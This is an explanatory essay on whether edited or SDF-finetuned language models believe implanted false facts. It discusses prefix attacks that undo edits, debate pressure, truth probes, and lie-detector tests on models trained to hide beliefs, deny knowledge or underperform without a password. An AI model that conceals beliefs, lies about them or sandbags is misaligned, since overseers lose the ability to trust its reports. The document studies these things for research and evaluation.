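Suppose an edited model says that cakes bake at 450°F but switches to 350°F when a user objects. It may have held the new claim and given it up, in which case its belief changed. Or it may have held the old claim all along and produced the new one only on the kinds of prompt the editor tried.

The content of the challenge therefore matters. If the model switches after being given a good reason to doubt 450°F, that may be a revision, but if only the setting changed, the switch suggests that the old answer was already there. Even then, the switch doesn't prove that the model never held the new claim. Someone who has moved house might write her old address on a form by mistake without believing that she still lives there.

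### When the old answer comes back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the ordinary prompt but returns to the original answer when certain text comes before the prompt. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for who is US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but gives Biden's if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

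They tried three kinds of prefix: a summary of up to three sentences from the old answer's Wikipedia article, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. For a prefix a, a prompt x, an old answer o and a new answer o*, they defined two measures:

- OM is the share of cases in which the model answers o when it reads a followed by x.
- OP is the share of cases in which P(o | a, x) > P(o* | a, x).

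OM requires the model to produce the old answer, while OP requires only that the old answer be more probable than the new one. The table gives OM for four of the seven methods tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The tests used false facts from the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
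| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

OP was the same or up to about five points higher. Without a prefix, all four methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case, so the usual test of an edit would have missed the problem.

Xie and colleagues kept a case only if a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, had already gone back to the old answer, so these percentages are not failure rates for edits in general. If 1,000 edits had yielded 100 such cases, AlphaEdit's 73% would mean 73 known failures, with the other 900 edits untested. The selection should make ROME and MEMIT look worse than AlphaEdit, because their failures helped determine which cases were included. AlphaEdit still did worst with two of the three prefixes.

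Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix to find out how the old answer returns. They then copied activations from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. In early layers, copying activations at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable. In later layers, copying them at the last token of the whole prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

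They also used a method called the logit lens, which treats an internal vector h as if it were the model's final output. It computes

P(t | h) = softmax(W_U h)

where t is a possible next token and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token. By this measure, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's name, but the old answer still ranked below it there. The old answer came in later, at the end of the prompt, through a few attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. When the researchers switched off the heads that contributed most to the old answer in Llama models edited with ROME, its average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and that of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore explain part of the effect, but the old answer was still ahead.

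They split a head's output into a weighted sum of fixed directions. In another set of runs, removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered that answer's probability from 61% to 49%. They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. This is what one would expect if ROME does not change the recall pathway that Nief and colleagues described.

A simpler explanation may be that the heads are partly copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt, since all three prefixes contain the old answer. An editor could check this by asking about someone who was neither the old answer nor the new one. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Angela Merkel" just as often, the prefix results would be weak evidence about what the edit left behind.

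Such a prefix might also overturn a trained fact, so an edit is superficial in an interesting sense only if it is easier to overturn than a trained fact. Suppose an unedited model makes the true answer 50 times as likely as a particular false one, and an edit multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the true one by 1,000, making it 20 times as likely. A prefix that multiplies the odds in favour of the true answer by 100 would then make the true answer 5 times as likely as the false one. But in the unedited model, an equally strong prefix in favour of the false answer would make it twice as likely as the true one.

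### Warnings, critiques and debates

Slocum and colleagues challenged the model without stating the old answer. In a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false", they asked it to answer from common sense, first principles and what it actually believed. They then asked about the Kansas vote on abortion. In the false story, voters approved the measure by 52% to 48%.

A model that had the false story only in its prompt now answered correctly that voters had rejected the amendment. It also gave the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the false story's "Value the Unborn". The model edited with AlphaEdit did the same. These details presumably came from the weights, so the old fact had survived in both models. The SDF model repeated the false result, the invented name and the margin.

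The Kansas models are typical. Across the 24 false facts, the warning made prompted models give the false answer much less often, but it had only a slight effect on SDF models. AlphaEdit also did badly under challenge, but this result is harder to interpret because its edits often failed to install the whole claim.

In another test, the researchers showed a model a passage that agreed with the false fact, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong with the passage. When the false fact was that the Kansas amendment had passed, the prompted model identified the error and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. The SDF model made a confused objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the falsehood, except when it was among the least plausible.

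The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned it, while SDF models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented story. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model eventually admitted that its account was "indeed problematic", but never said that the amendment had failed. The SDF model praised Claude's analysis but kept to the false result.

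The strength of the critic's arguments matters. In the Kansas debate with the SDF model, the critic mainly argued that a 52–48 margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal consequences. This is a poor argument because close votes often change laws, and someone who sincerely believed the amendment had passed would have no reason to give way to it. Citing the official result would have been a much harder test.

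The kind of fact also matters. For events after the end of the model's training text, the model has no old fact to return to, so surviving a challenge shows little. Earlier events and subtle technical falsehoods are more informative tests, and SDF facts mostly held up in both. Egregious facts held up much less well.

These results make it unlikely that SDF models are just playing along. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false story was true. It scored well on ordinary questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They also tested scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

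Another possibility is that SDF only trains models to give the false answer when asked directly. To test this, the researchers surrounded the question with up to ten distracting clauses, which can weaken the effects of shallow finetuning. The SDF models gave the false answer as often as they did without the clauses.

### More time to think

Slocum and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer would help a model detect a falsehood it had absorbed, as it might help a person. They used SDF to install six false facts in Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason in text before it answers. Two of the facts were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the end of the training text.

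The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, gave instructions for increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day. They also forced exact lengths by cutting the reasoning off or preventing the model from ending it. Each time, they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted anything else it knew.

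More reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched between the edited and original facts partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one passage about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. It evidently still had the old fact, but treated it as something other people say.

The test stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that Qwen mostly repeated itself. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to criticise deeply held beliefs, but future training might. Among ordinary models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, but even the largest is much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

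Longer reasoning can also only help so much, because it gives the model no new evidence about ovens, and SDF has changed some of the premises the model reasons from. If one of those premises is now that professional bakers use 450°F, careful reasoning may lead back to 450°F. The model rarely changed its answer, but when it did, it usually moved from false to true on egregious facts and from true to false on plausible ones.

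### The inverse cube law again

The model calculated with an inverse cube law but rejected it on inspection. This rejection is weaker evidence than it seems that the model believed the real inverse square law all along.

The request for criticism gives the model new information because it implies that something in the text is false. Suppose the text makes ten independent claims, and the model gives the inverse cube law a credence of 0.7 and each of the others 0.95. Given that exactly one claim is false, the probability that it is a particular claim is proportional to (1 − c) / c, where c is the credence in that claim. This ratio is about 0.43 for the law and 0.053 for each of the others, so the probability that the law is the false claim is about 0.43 / (0.43 + 9 × 0.053), or a little under one half, compared with about 6% for each other claim. The model should therefore name the law, even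 though its credence in the law was 0.7 before the request.

A better test would also show the model a text that states the inverse square law, with the same warning. If the model objected only to the inverse cube law, its criticism would probably have been based on the old fact. If it objected to whichever law the text stated, it would just be criticizing the most prominent claim.

In a related test, Slocum and colleagues had SDF models criticise answers that the models had just given. In some cases, the models found the falsehood more easily if the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Attribution does not change whether an answer is true, so these tests partly measure how willing a model is to contradict itself.

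### Trained facts under pressure

Calling edited facts shallow because they give way under pressure is unfair if trained facts do too. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested five trained claims that should be about as secure as any: the Earth is round, the Apollo landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4.

They began each conversation with the opposite claim, which the model rejected, and then tried to make it back down. They used four kinds of pressure:

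- **Epistemic**: the model only repeats its training data and can't check whether the data are right.
- **Relational**: a partner or friend should trust the user.
- **Concession exploitation**: the model has already admitted to some uncertainty and should apply it here.
- **Meta-argumentative**: the user describes the model's habits of argument and tells it to stop relying on them.

None of this is evidence about the Earth or arithmetic in particular. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one. Admitting uncertainty didn't count as a failure if the model kept affirming the true claim.

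The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They got every model to give up claims it had first defended. The older models typically took between three and eight turns. Under relational pressure, GPT-4o and one version of DeepSeek Reasoner both said that the Earth is flat, and GPT-4o added that ships recede into the distance rather than dip below the horizon.

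Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. The researchers then argued that a model that can only check its reasoning by using that same reasoning has no right to reject any particular claim. If this failed, they described how the model was avoiding the conclusion, and every model that had held out until then gave way.

Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if it happened in any run, so their results show that failures can happen but not how often. They also adapted the pressure until it worked. They did not test people, who might also say odd things after 20 turns of such pressure, and they can't rule out that some models agreed with the user without any change in belief. Still, the study shows that even a very well supported trained fact can give way in conversation.

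This makes the SDF results look more impressive than they did alone, but the two studies can't be compared directly. They used different models and arguments, and scored uncertainty differently. If a model ends a debate by saying it can't tell who is right, Sokol and colleagues count this as giving way, whereas Slocum and colleagues leave the answer out of the score.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues gave models a simulated task in which a web search returned a detailed account of the subject. SDF models often gave up the false fact when the account was true, and the unedited model often gave up the true fact when the account was false. The two effects were about the same size for most classes of fact. SDF facts and trained facts therefore seem about equally resistant to this kind of evidence.

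### Should a believer hold firm?

Slocum and colleagues treat robustness as one sign of deep belief, and some work on human belief supports this. Sokol and colleagues cite research suggesting that people defend their most central beliefs by rationalising, even when they recognise the evidence against those beliefs. They also cite Wittgenstein's idea that some certainties, such as "I have hands", are not based on evidence, because they help to settle what counts as evidence. But people also hold on to beliefs out of pride or stubbornness. A model that keeps an edited fact whatever anyone says may believe it deeply, or may be unable to take reasons into account.

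The warning about finetuning shows the problem most clearly. A rational believer who hears that one of her beliefs was implanted should become less confident, like someone who learns about the Napoleon pill, but how much less depends on whether she can tell which belief it was. If a model has a credence of 0.95 that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and q is the chance that this is the implanted falsehood, its credence should fall to roughly 0.95(1 − q). If the falsehood could be any one of thousands of beliefs, the credence hardly changes. If the model thinks there is an even chance that the warning refers to cakes, its credence should fall to about 0.48.

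SDF models may have trouble identifying which belief to doubt. Models trained with the tag and ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues normally use could rarely name the implanted fact when asked what false information they had learned. They often mentioned it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise. A model might therefore keep its answer after a warning because it fails to connect the warning to the implanted fact.

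The wording of the warning also makes the right response unclear. The model is told to give the answer it actually believes, so a model that sincerely believes the 450°F figure would comply by repeating it. The scoring records only the model's answer, not its confidence, so a model whose credence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 could get the same score as before. To test whether models respond rationally to the warning, researchers would have to measure credences before and after it.

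SDF models do seem too slow to respond to some good reasons to doubt an edited fact. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that contradicted the false claim, the models generally kept it and said vaguely that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before editing it, and it adopted the false facts just as readily. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because nothing in the article indicated that this model would be edited.

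Other results suggest that the models do weigh reasons to some extent. They gave up egregious facts most easily, and those facts most clearly contradict the rest of their knowledge. They also responded more to documents from a web search than to a user's assertions, which is sensible if documents are usually more reliable. But a false document persuaded the unedited model too, which suggests that it responds to evidence without judging it very well.

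Models should sometimes respond differently to challenges to trained facts and edited ones. Sokol and colleagues told models that if their training data had mostly contained the opposite claim, they would have affirmed it with the same stability. This is a poor reason to doubt that the Earth is round, because if it is round, people are unlikely to have filled the training data with claims that it is flat. It is a good reason to doubt the edited claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, since the editor could have chosen any temperature. A model that responded well to reasons would therefore stay confident about the Earth and become less sure about the cakes. The evidence so far looks closer to the reverse, although no one has yet tested the same model with this argument on both claims.

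## Does the model represent edited facts as true?

A model edited to answer "450°F" instead of "350°F" can keep giving the new answer through four rounds of debate, and it may still be unclear whether the model believes that answer. A model that believes the claim and one that has only learned to act as if it does could write the same replies. Nobody can test every prompt, but the models' activations might show which one would go back to 350°F on an untested prompt.

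Asking the model what it believes doesn't help much. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model probably doesn't examine its own activations to answer such a question. It only has to give the kind of reasonable answer its training favoured. Everything in the prompt can also affect the answer, including a request to be sincere.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with models that other researchers trained to misbehave only after a trigger phrase. Such a model may be deceiving people strategically, or it may only be responding to the phrase by reflex, as an edited model might respond to questions about cakes.

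### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each statement they record the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average hidden state of the training set to get h̃, and fit a vector w so that

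P(true) = σ(w · h̃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They call w the truth direction. If hidden states had only two dimensions and w were (2, −1), a statement with h̃ = (1, 0.5) would get σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the probe would classify it as true. A statement with h̃ = (−0.5, 1) would get about 0.12.

The probe's input is these numbers, not the text itself. It learns whatever pattern in them best predicts the researchers' labels, and that pattern may reflect something other than truth.

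### Early failures and later repairs

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, on negated scientific facts. To help the probes handle negation, they added negated statements about companies to the training set, along with the plain versions of the scientific facts in the test. The probes still classified only 53 to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly.

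They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that keep this penalty small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. But a probe can make both terms small by detecting the word "not". At LLaMA's last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, whether or not they were true. The penalty was tiny, but the accuracy was 55%.

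More training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that it would isolate truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to find in textbooks. A probe that detected common belief would therefore do almost as well in testing as one that detected truth. This matters for SDF because the invented documents say that professional bakers use 450°F. A probe for common belief might classify the 450°F claim as true because the model had learned that bakers believe it.

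They also imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them. Recovering 350°F from an edited model with a probe would therefore not show that the model believed it. The model would also have to use that information, as Herrmann and Levinstein later required of any belief-like representation.

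Poulis and colleagues have since found that a probe's accuracy on negated statements depends heavily on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, it misclassified almost all the negated versions. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds correctly. The strongest relevant signal in the early layers depends on whether a sentence contains a negation, while a more general truth signal dominates later. This can't fully explain the 2023 failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of an older model.

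Poulis and colleagues found that the later probes worked best when the model only had to recall a fact, and less well when it had to count or do arithmetic in several steps. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction. A claim about oven temperature is at least the kind of simple fact for which probes work best.

### Truth, likelihood and obedience

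In most training sets, the true answer is also the one the model is most likely to give and the one its instructions call for. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests to pull these apart:

- **Likelihood**: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes a false answer to the next question more likely than a true one.
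- **Compliance**: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.
- **Persona belief**: the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so.

Eight probes from earlier work on truth, lies and deception each failed at least one of three tests. A set of 8,916 answers from three models included some that the models gave while playing 15 characters with false views, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes could not tell true answers from false ones when both followed the same character's prompt. A new probe did better than all eight and passed all three tests. Its training data included elementary facts with answers that conflicted with the instructions.

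von Klinski and colleagues tested no edited facts, but edited facts are especially open to these confusions. A direct edit is a calculation meant to make "450°F" more likely, so a probe that tracked likelihood would classify the edited claim as true for that reason alone. A system prompt that asserts 450°F makes it the obedient answer. An editor could check for the first problem by using the scoring rule to make an unedited model favour "450°F". If the probe then classified 450°F as true, its verdict on the edited model would be poor evidence of belief.

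### The ordinary probe on edited facts

Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of the edited Llama 70B model. They confirmed that it also worked on simple statements from other datasets. They then turned each multiple-choice question about an edited fact into two statements, one with the edited answer and one with the original. An edit succeeded on a question only if the probe classified the edited answer as true and the original as false, so a probe that classified every statement as true would have given a success rate of zero.

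Both SDF and prompting had high success rates, except on the most egregious facts. By this measure, the model represented the new claim as true and stopped representing the old one as true.

The prompting result makes the SDF result less impressive. A prompted model's weights still contain the old fact, and these models often stopped asserting the false one in debate. If the ordinary probe classifies a prompted claim as true, it can't be measuring how firmly the model holds the claim. It may be detecting what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which would count as an active belief but not a lasting one. Or it may be detecting that the model is following the prompt. That can't explain why SDF facts pass the same probe, since there is no prompt to follow, but likelihood still could.

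### A probe trained to find the implants

Slocum and colleagues also tried a much harder test. They used SDF to put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted, for a total of 60 subject areas, or domains. They trained a linear probe at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones in 59 domains, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each domain.

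The ordinary probe was trained on general knowledge, but this one was trained on implanted facts. Some of those facts were true, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents. Its training data also included 20 facts that had not been implanted, so it had to classify ordinary knowledge as true too.

The probe detected most of the false implanted facts. It missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff, and three of the five about plausible events before it. The post-cutoff facts didn't conflict with anything the model had already learned, so the three earlier ones are better evidence that an SDF fact can come to resemble a trained one, though three is a small sample.

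The test is informative because the probe's direction has to come from the other 59 domains. Each hidden state in this model consists of 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear probe to separate almost any small set of statements it has trained on. Even so, an escape does not establish that the model represents a false fact as true, because whatever marks the fact as false could be specific to that fact. A nonlinear probe or another layer might also give a different result.

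### Why a detectable fact may still be a belief

The model may still believe some of the implants that the probe detected. Similarly, a good enough brain scan might separate the facts a bilingual woman learned in Spanish from those she learned in English, even though she believes both.

To find out what the stricter probe had picked up, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Besides features for truth and falsehood, they found features for what they call "normalness", which respond to text that is, for example, statistically typical or culturally conservative. The probe may have exploited the many words for surprise in the synthetic documents, but people can believe something and still find it surprising. An editor could test the probe on strange facts from pretraining, such as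 that octopuses have three hearts. If it gave those low scores too, it would be detecting strangeness.

The probe also used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is more worrying for SDF, since a person can suppose that cakes bake at 450°F without believing it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like hypotheticals.

When Slocum and colleagues left the true implants out of the training data, the probe detected more of the false facts about earlier events, though it still missed some of them and all of those about later events. So the probe was probably detecting, in part, a mark that SDF leaves on any fact, true or false. The researchers note that in future, a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might notice this mark and infer that the fact was false.

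### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief in a different way. To get the effects of SDF without a separate training run for every fact, they trained a single model to treat any fact inside a tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF. The loss covers only the document that follows the tag, so the model learns to write as if whatever is in the tag were true.

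The researchers drew on a bank of about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with roughly 200 to 500 documents for each fact in their main training set. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

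Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.86 as the number of training facts grew, and had already reached 0.65 at 100 facts. Each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. The rate counts only responses that use the tagged fact without citing the prompt. The number of documents grew along with the number of facts, so longer training may account for part of the gain.

Some of the rise was a change in how the model talked about the fact. When the original model used a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. After training, it often presented the fact as its own knowledge. One trained model, given a tag about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, wrote "I remember" in its reasoning, although the claim was in its prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the tagged fact in about 90% of responses after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts. It used the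 fact without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

Sutradhar and Roger compared the method with ordinary SDF by training 25 more models on one false fact each. For facts that contradicted something the model already knew, prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates. It did less well on practical tasks, where the model cited the prompt more often, and on events after the end of the training text.

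When a user pushed back, the prompt-conditioned model also abandoned the fact more often than models with ordinary SDF did. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. In one set of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the tagged fact after both rebuttals 47% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

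### Counting words for falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to look for disbelief that the model didn't express. This lens refines the logit lens, which Xie and colleagues used to trace old answers. It adds a first step, multiplying the hidden state by a matrix J that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final hidden state. The lens then lists the words that the activation makes more likely, including words the model may never write.

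The table shows how many of the top ten tokens were words for falsehood or confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Each count is an average over layers 16 to 28 at the end of the tag, where the model has just read the whole fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
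| Ordinary SDF | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The original model evidently represents false facts as false, and each kind of training almost eliminates that representation for the facts it targets. Because the researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, they repeated the measurement with a lens fitted to each trained model and got much the same result.

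This is better evidence than the model's answers, but it can also be explained without belief. Prompt-conditioned training rewards the model for continuing smoothly from whatever is in the tag, so the model may have stopped checking tagged claims, just as a person reading a story aloud doesn't keep thinking "false". Another test put false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones, so training had also made the models less likely to register untagged falsehoods.

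In the prompt-conditioned model, a fact's count had no relationship to how firmly the model defended it (a correlation of 0.03). If a low count indicated belief, the model should defend the facts with the lowest counts most firmly. That pattern appeared only after the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning (−0.37).

The belief rate rose on most tests after that further training, but the training rewarded nearly the same thing that the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned not to mention the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In an extreme case, the model in one of their failed runs reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning. They used the Jacobian lens partly because they had not trained against it, but its count of falsity words would also become harder to trust if someone rewarded a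 model for keeping that count low.

### Accepting things that don't exist

An SDF model might accept 450°F because it has learned something about cakes, or because it has become readier to accept things in general. Sutradhar and Roger tested for the second effect by asking models whether various things were real or fictional. For each entity e, they computed

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

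and subtracted the average for 24 fictional entities from the average for 24 real ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation. The fictional entities were names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, and each had a real counterpart of the same type.

The original model scored 0.938, the prompt-conditioned model scored 0.842, and the ordinary SDF models averaged 0.620. The SDF models gave real things as high a probability of being real as the original model did, but they gave invented things an average probability of 0.343, compared with 0.008 for the original model. They did much better on famous fictions such as Hogwarts, which they had learned about in pretraining.

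Each of these SDF models had learned just one false fact, so training on confident documents about a single falsehood seems to make a model more likely to represent claims about unfamiliar names as true. Ordinary pretraining left the model able to tell olivine from orrenite, but SDF damaged that ability. This makes an SDF fact look less like a trained one, even if the model represents both as true. An editor who finds that a probe classifies an edited claim as true should also check how it classifies invented claims that the edit never mentioned.

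### Testing a detector of belief

Probes and lenses would be easier to interpret if researchers could test them on models whose beliefs they already knew. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* why this is circular. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say, but proving that a model does so is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only use lies that some method can already detect, which may be the ones that are easy to detect.

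Testing a truth probe on edits requires some edited facts that the model believes and some that it only repeats. Facts in a system prompt may not be clear examples of repetition, because a model might believe them for the length of a conversation. If so, the ordinary probe may have been right to classify them as true.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to conceal something. For three of them, including models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. For another three, including models that give hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data, the developers had looked for beliefs but could not rule out conditioned responses. The seventh family provided the best evidence of belief. Its models were trained to assume that the user is a man, or that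 the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But when Cooney and colleagues tested an earlier version trained to assume the user is a woman, it assumed a man 23% of the time.

The researchers then trained 13 models of their own that reason in text before answering. They trained one to believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote the feminine "allée", but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only answers in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not faithfully reflect what happens inside the model, so they also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of these cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

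They tested four detectors on these models. The table gives balanced accuracy for the three that don't read the model's reasoning. This measure weights lies and honest answers equally, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Lies a prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
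| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. The probe on the model's statement still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

Cooney and colleagues fitted each detector separately to each trained model, so the drop wasn't caused by using an old probe on new weights. They also tested the original models with a prompt describing the gender behaviour instead of training them on it. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, which suggests that finetuning made the lies harder to detect. The other two detectors did poorly even with the prompt. SDF is also a form of finetuning, so a probe that works on prompted facts may not work on edited ones.

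Simple methods of detecting a model's lies are hard to beat. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that a model's answers about whether its own statements were truthful ranked a true statement above a lie about 82% of the time, even though some of the lies came from finetuning. Anthropic's best method, asking a model finetuned for honesty, raised this to 88%.

Results may differ in stronger models. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on prompted lies in 31 open models, and all four worked better in more capable models. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, has little ability to report on its own states. A 2026 ranking they cite places Llama 3.3 70B below a reasoning model with only 2 billion weights.

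Cooney and colleagues also list how a model acquired a belief as a kind of evidence, one that needs no detector. Researchers commonly assume that a model believes widely known facts because they appeared throughout its pretraining data. That seems reasonable for 350°F. The same argument would support belief in 450°F only if SDF had already been shown to produce beliefs, which is what Slocum and colleagues were using the probes to find out.

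## Does the evidence used to install a fact make a difference?

An editor who uses SDF controls all the evidence a model is given for the new claim. She can change the number of documents, attribute them to famous institutions or leave them unattributed, or put a warning at the top of each one. If the model's belief depends on how good the evidence is, these choices should affect it.

Suppose a careful reader puts the odds of the 450°F claim at 1 to 100, and each independent document is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true. Ten such documents multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ (1,024), raising them to about 10 to 1. Ten copies of one document only double the odds, and ten documents the reader knows were invented don't change them. A model that only learns to predict text might respond very differently, because it is trained to predict copied and invented documents too.

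### More documents and more varied ones

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to give the false answer between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. More plausible facts were well established by 10,000 documents, while egregious ones kept getting stronger up to 40,000.

A rational reader and a model that only predicts text would both need more evidence for a less plausible claim. In the simplest picture of training, a single number z holds the log odds of the new answer, so its probability is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each training document raises z by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. While p is close to 0, each document adds about η to the log odds, so a claim that starts with lower odds needs more documents. A rational reader's log odds also rise by addition, with each independent piece of evidence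 adding the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

The effect of prior plausibility is ambiguous for the same reason. Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible the unedited model found each of their 24 false facts. Its plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted SDF's success only weakly. The probability it gave the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted success much better, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

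Repeating documents is a better way to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of practice. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model saw each one many times. For the more plausible facts, they could cut the number of documents substantially without weakening the belief. For one egregious fact, cutting it from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. A person who reads the same article 20 times has no more evidence than after the first reading, so for plausible facts, repetition seems to have much of the effect that new evidence would have.

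Variety had a different effect, mainly improving how well models applied the fact indirectly. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Variety more likely helped by giving the model practice in using the claim in more settings than by providing independent evidence. Independent evidence should also have made the direct answers firmer, unless those were already near their ceiling.

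Adding material didn't always help. When the researchers applied many different rewrites of each claim with AlphaEdit, they got no consistent improvement. When they added a system prompt asserting the false fact to a model already trained on it with SDF, the model became less likely to accept egregious facts.

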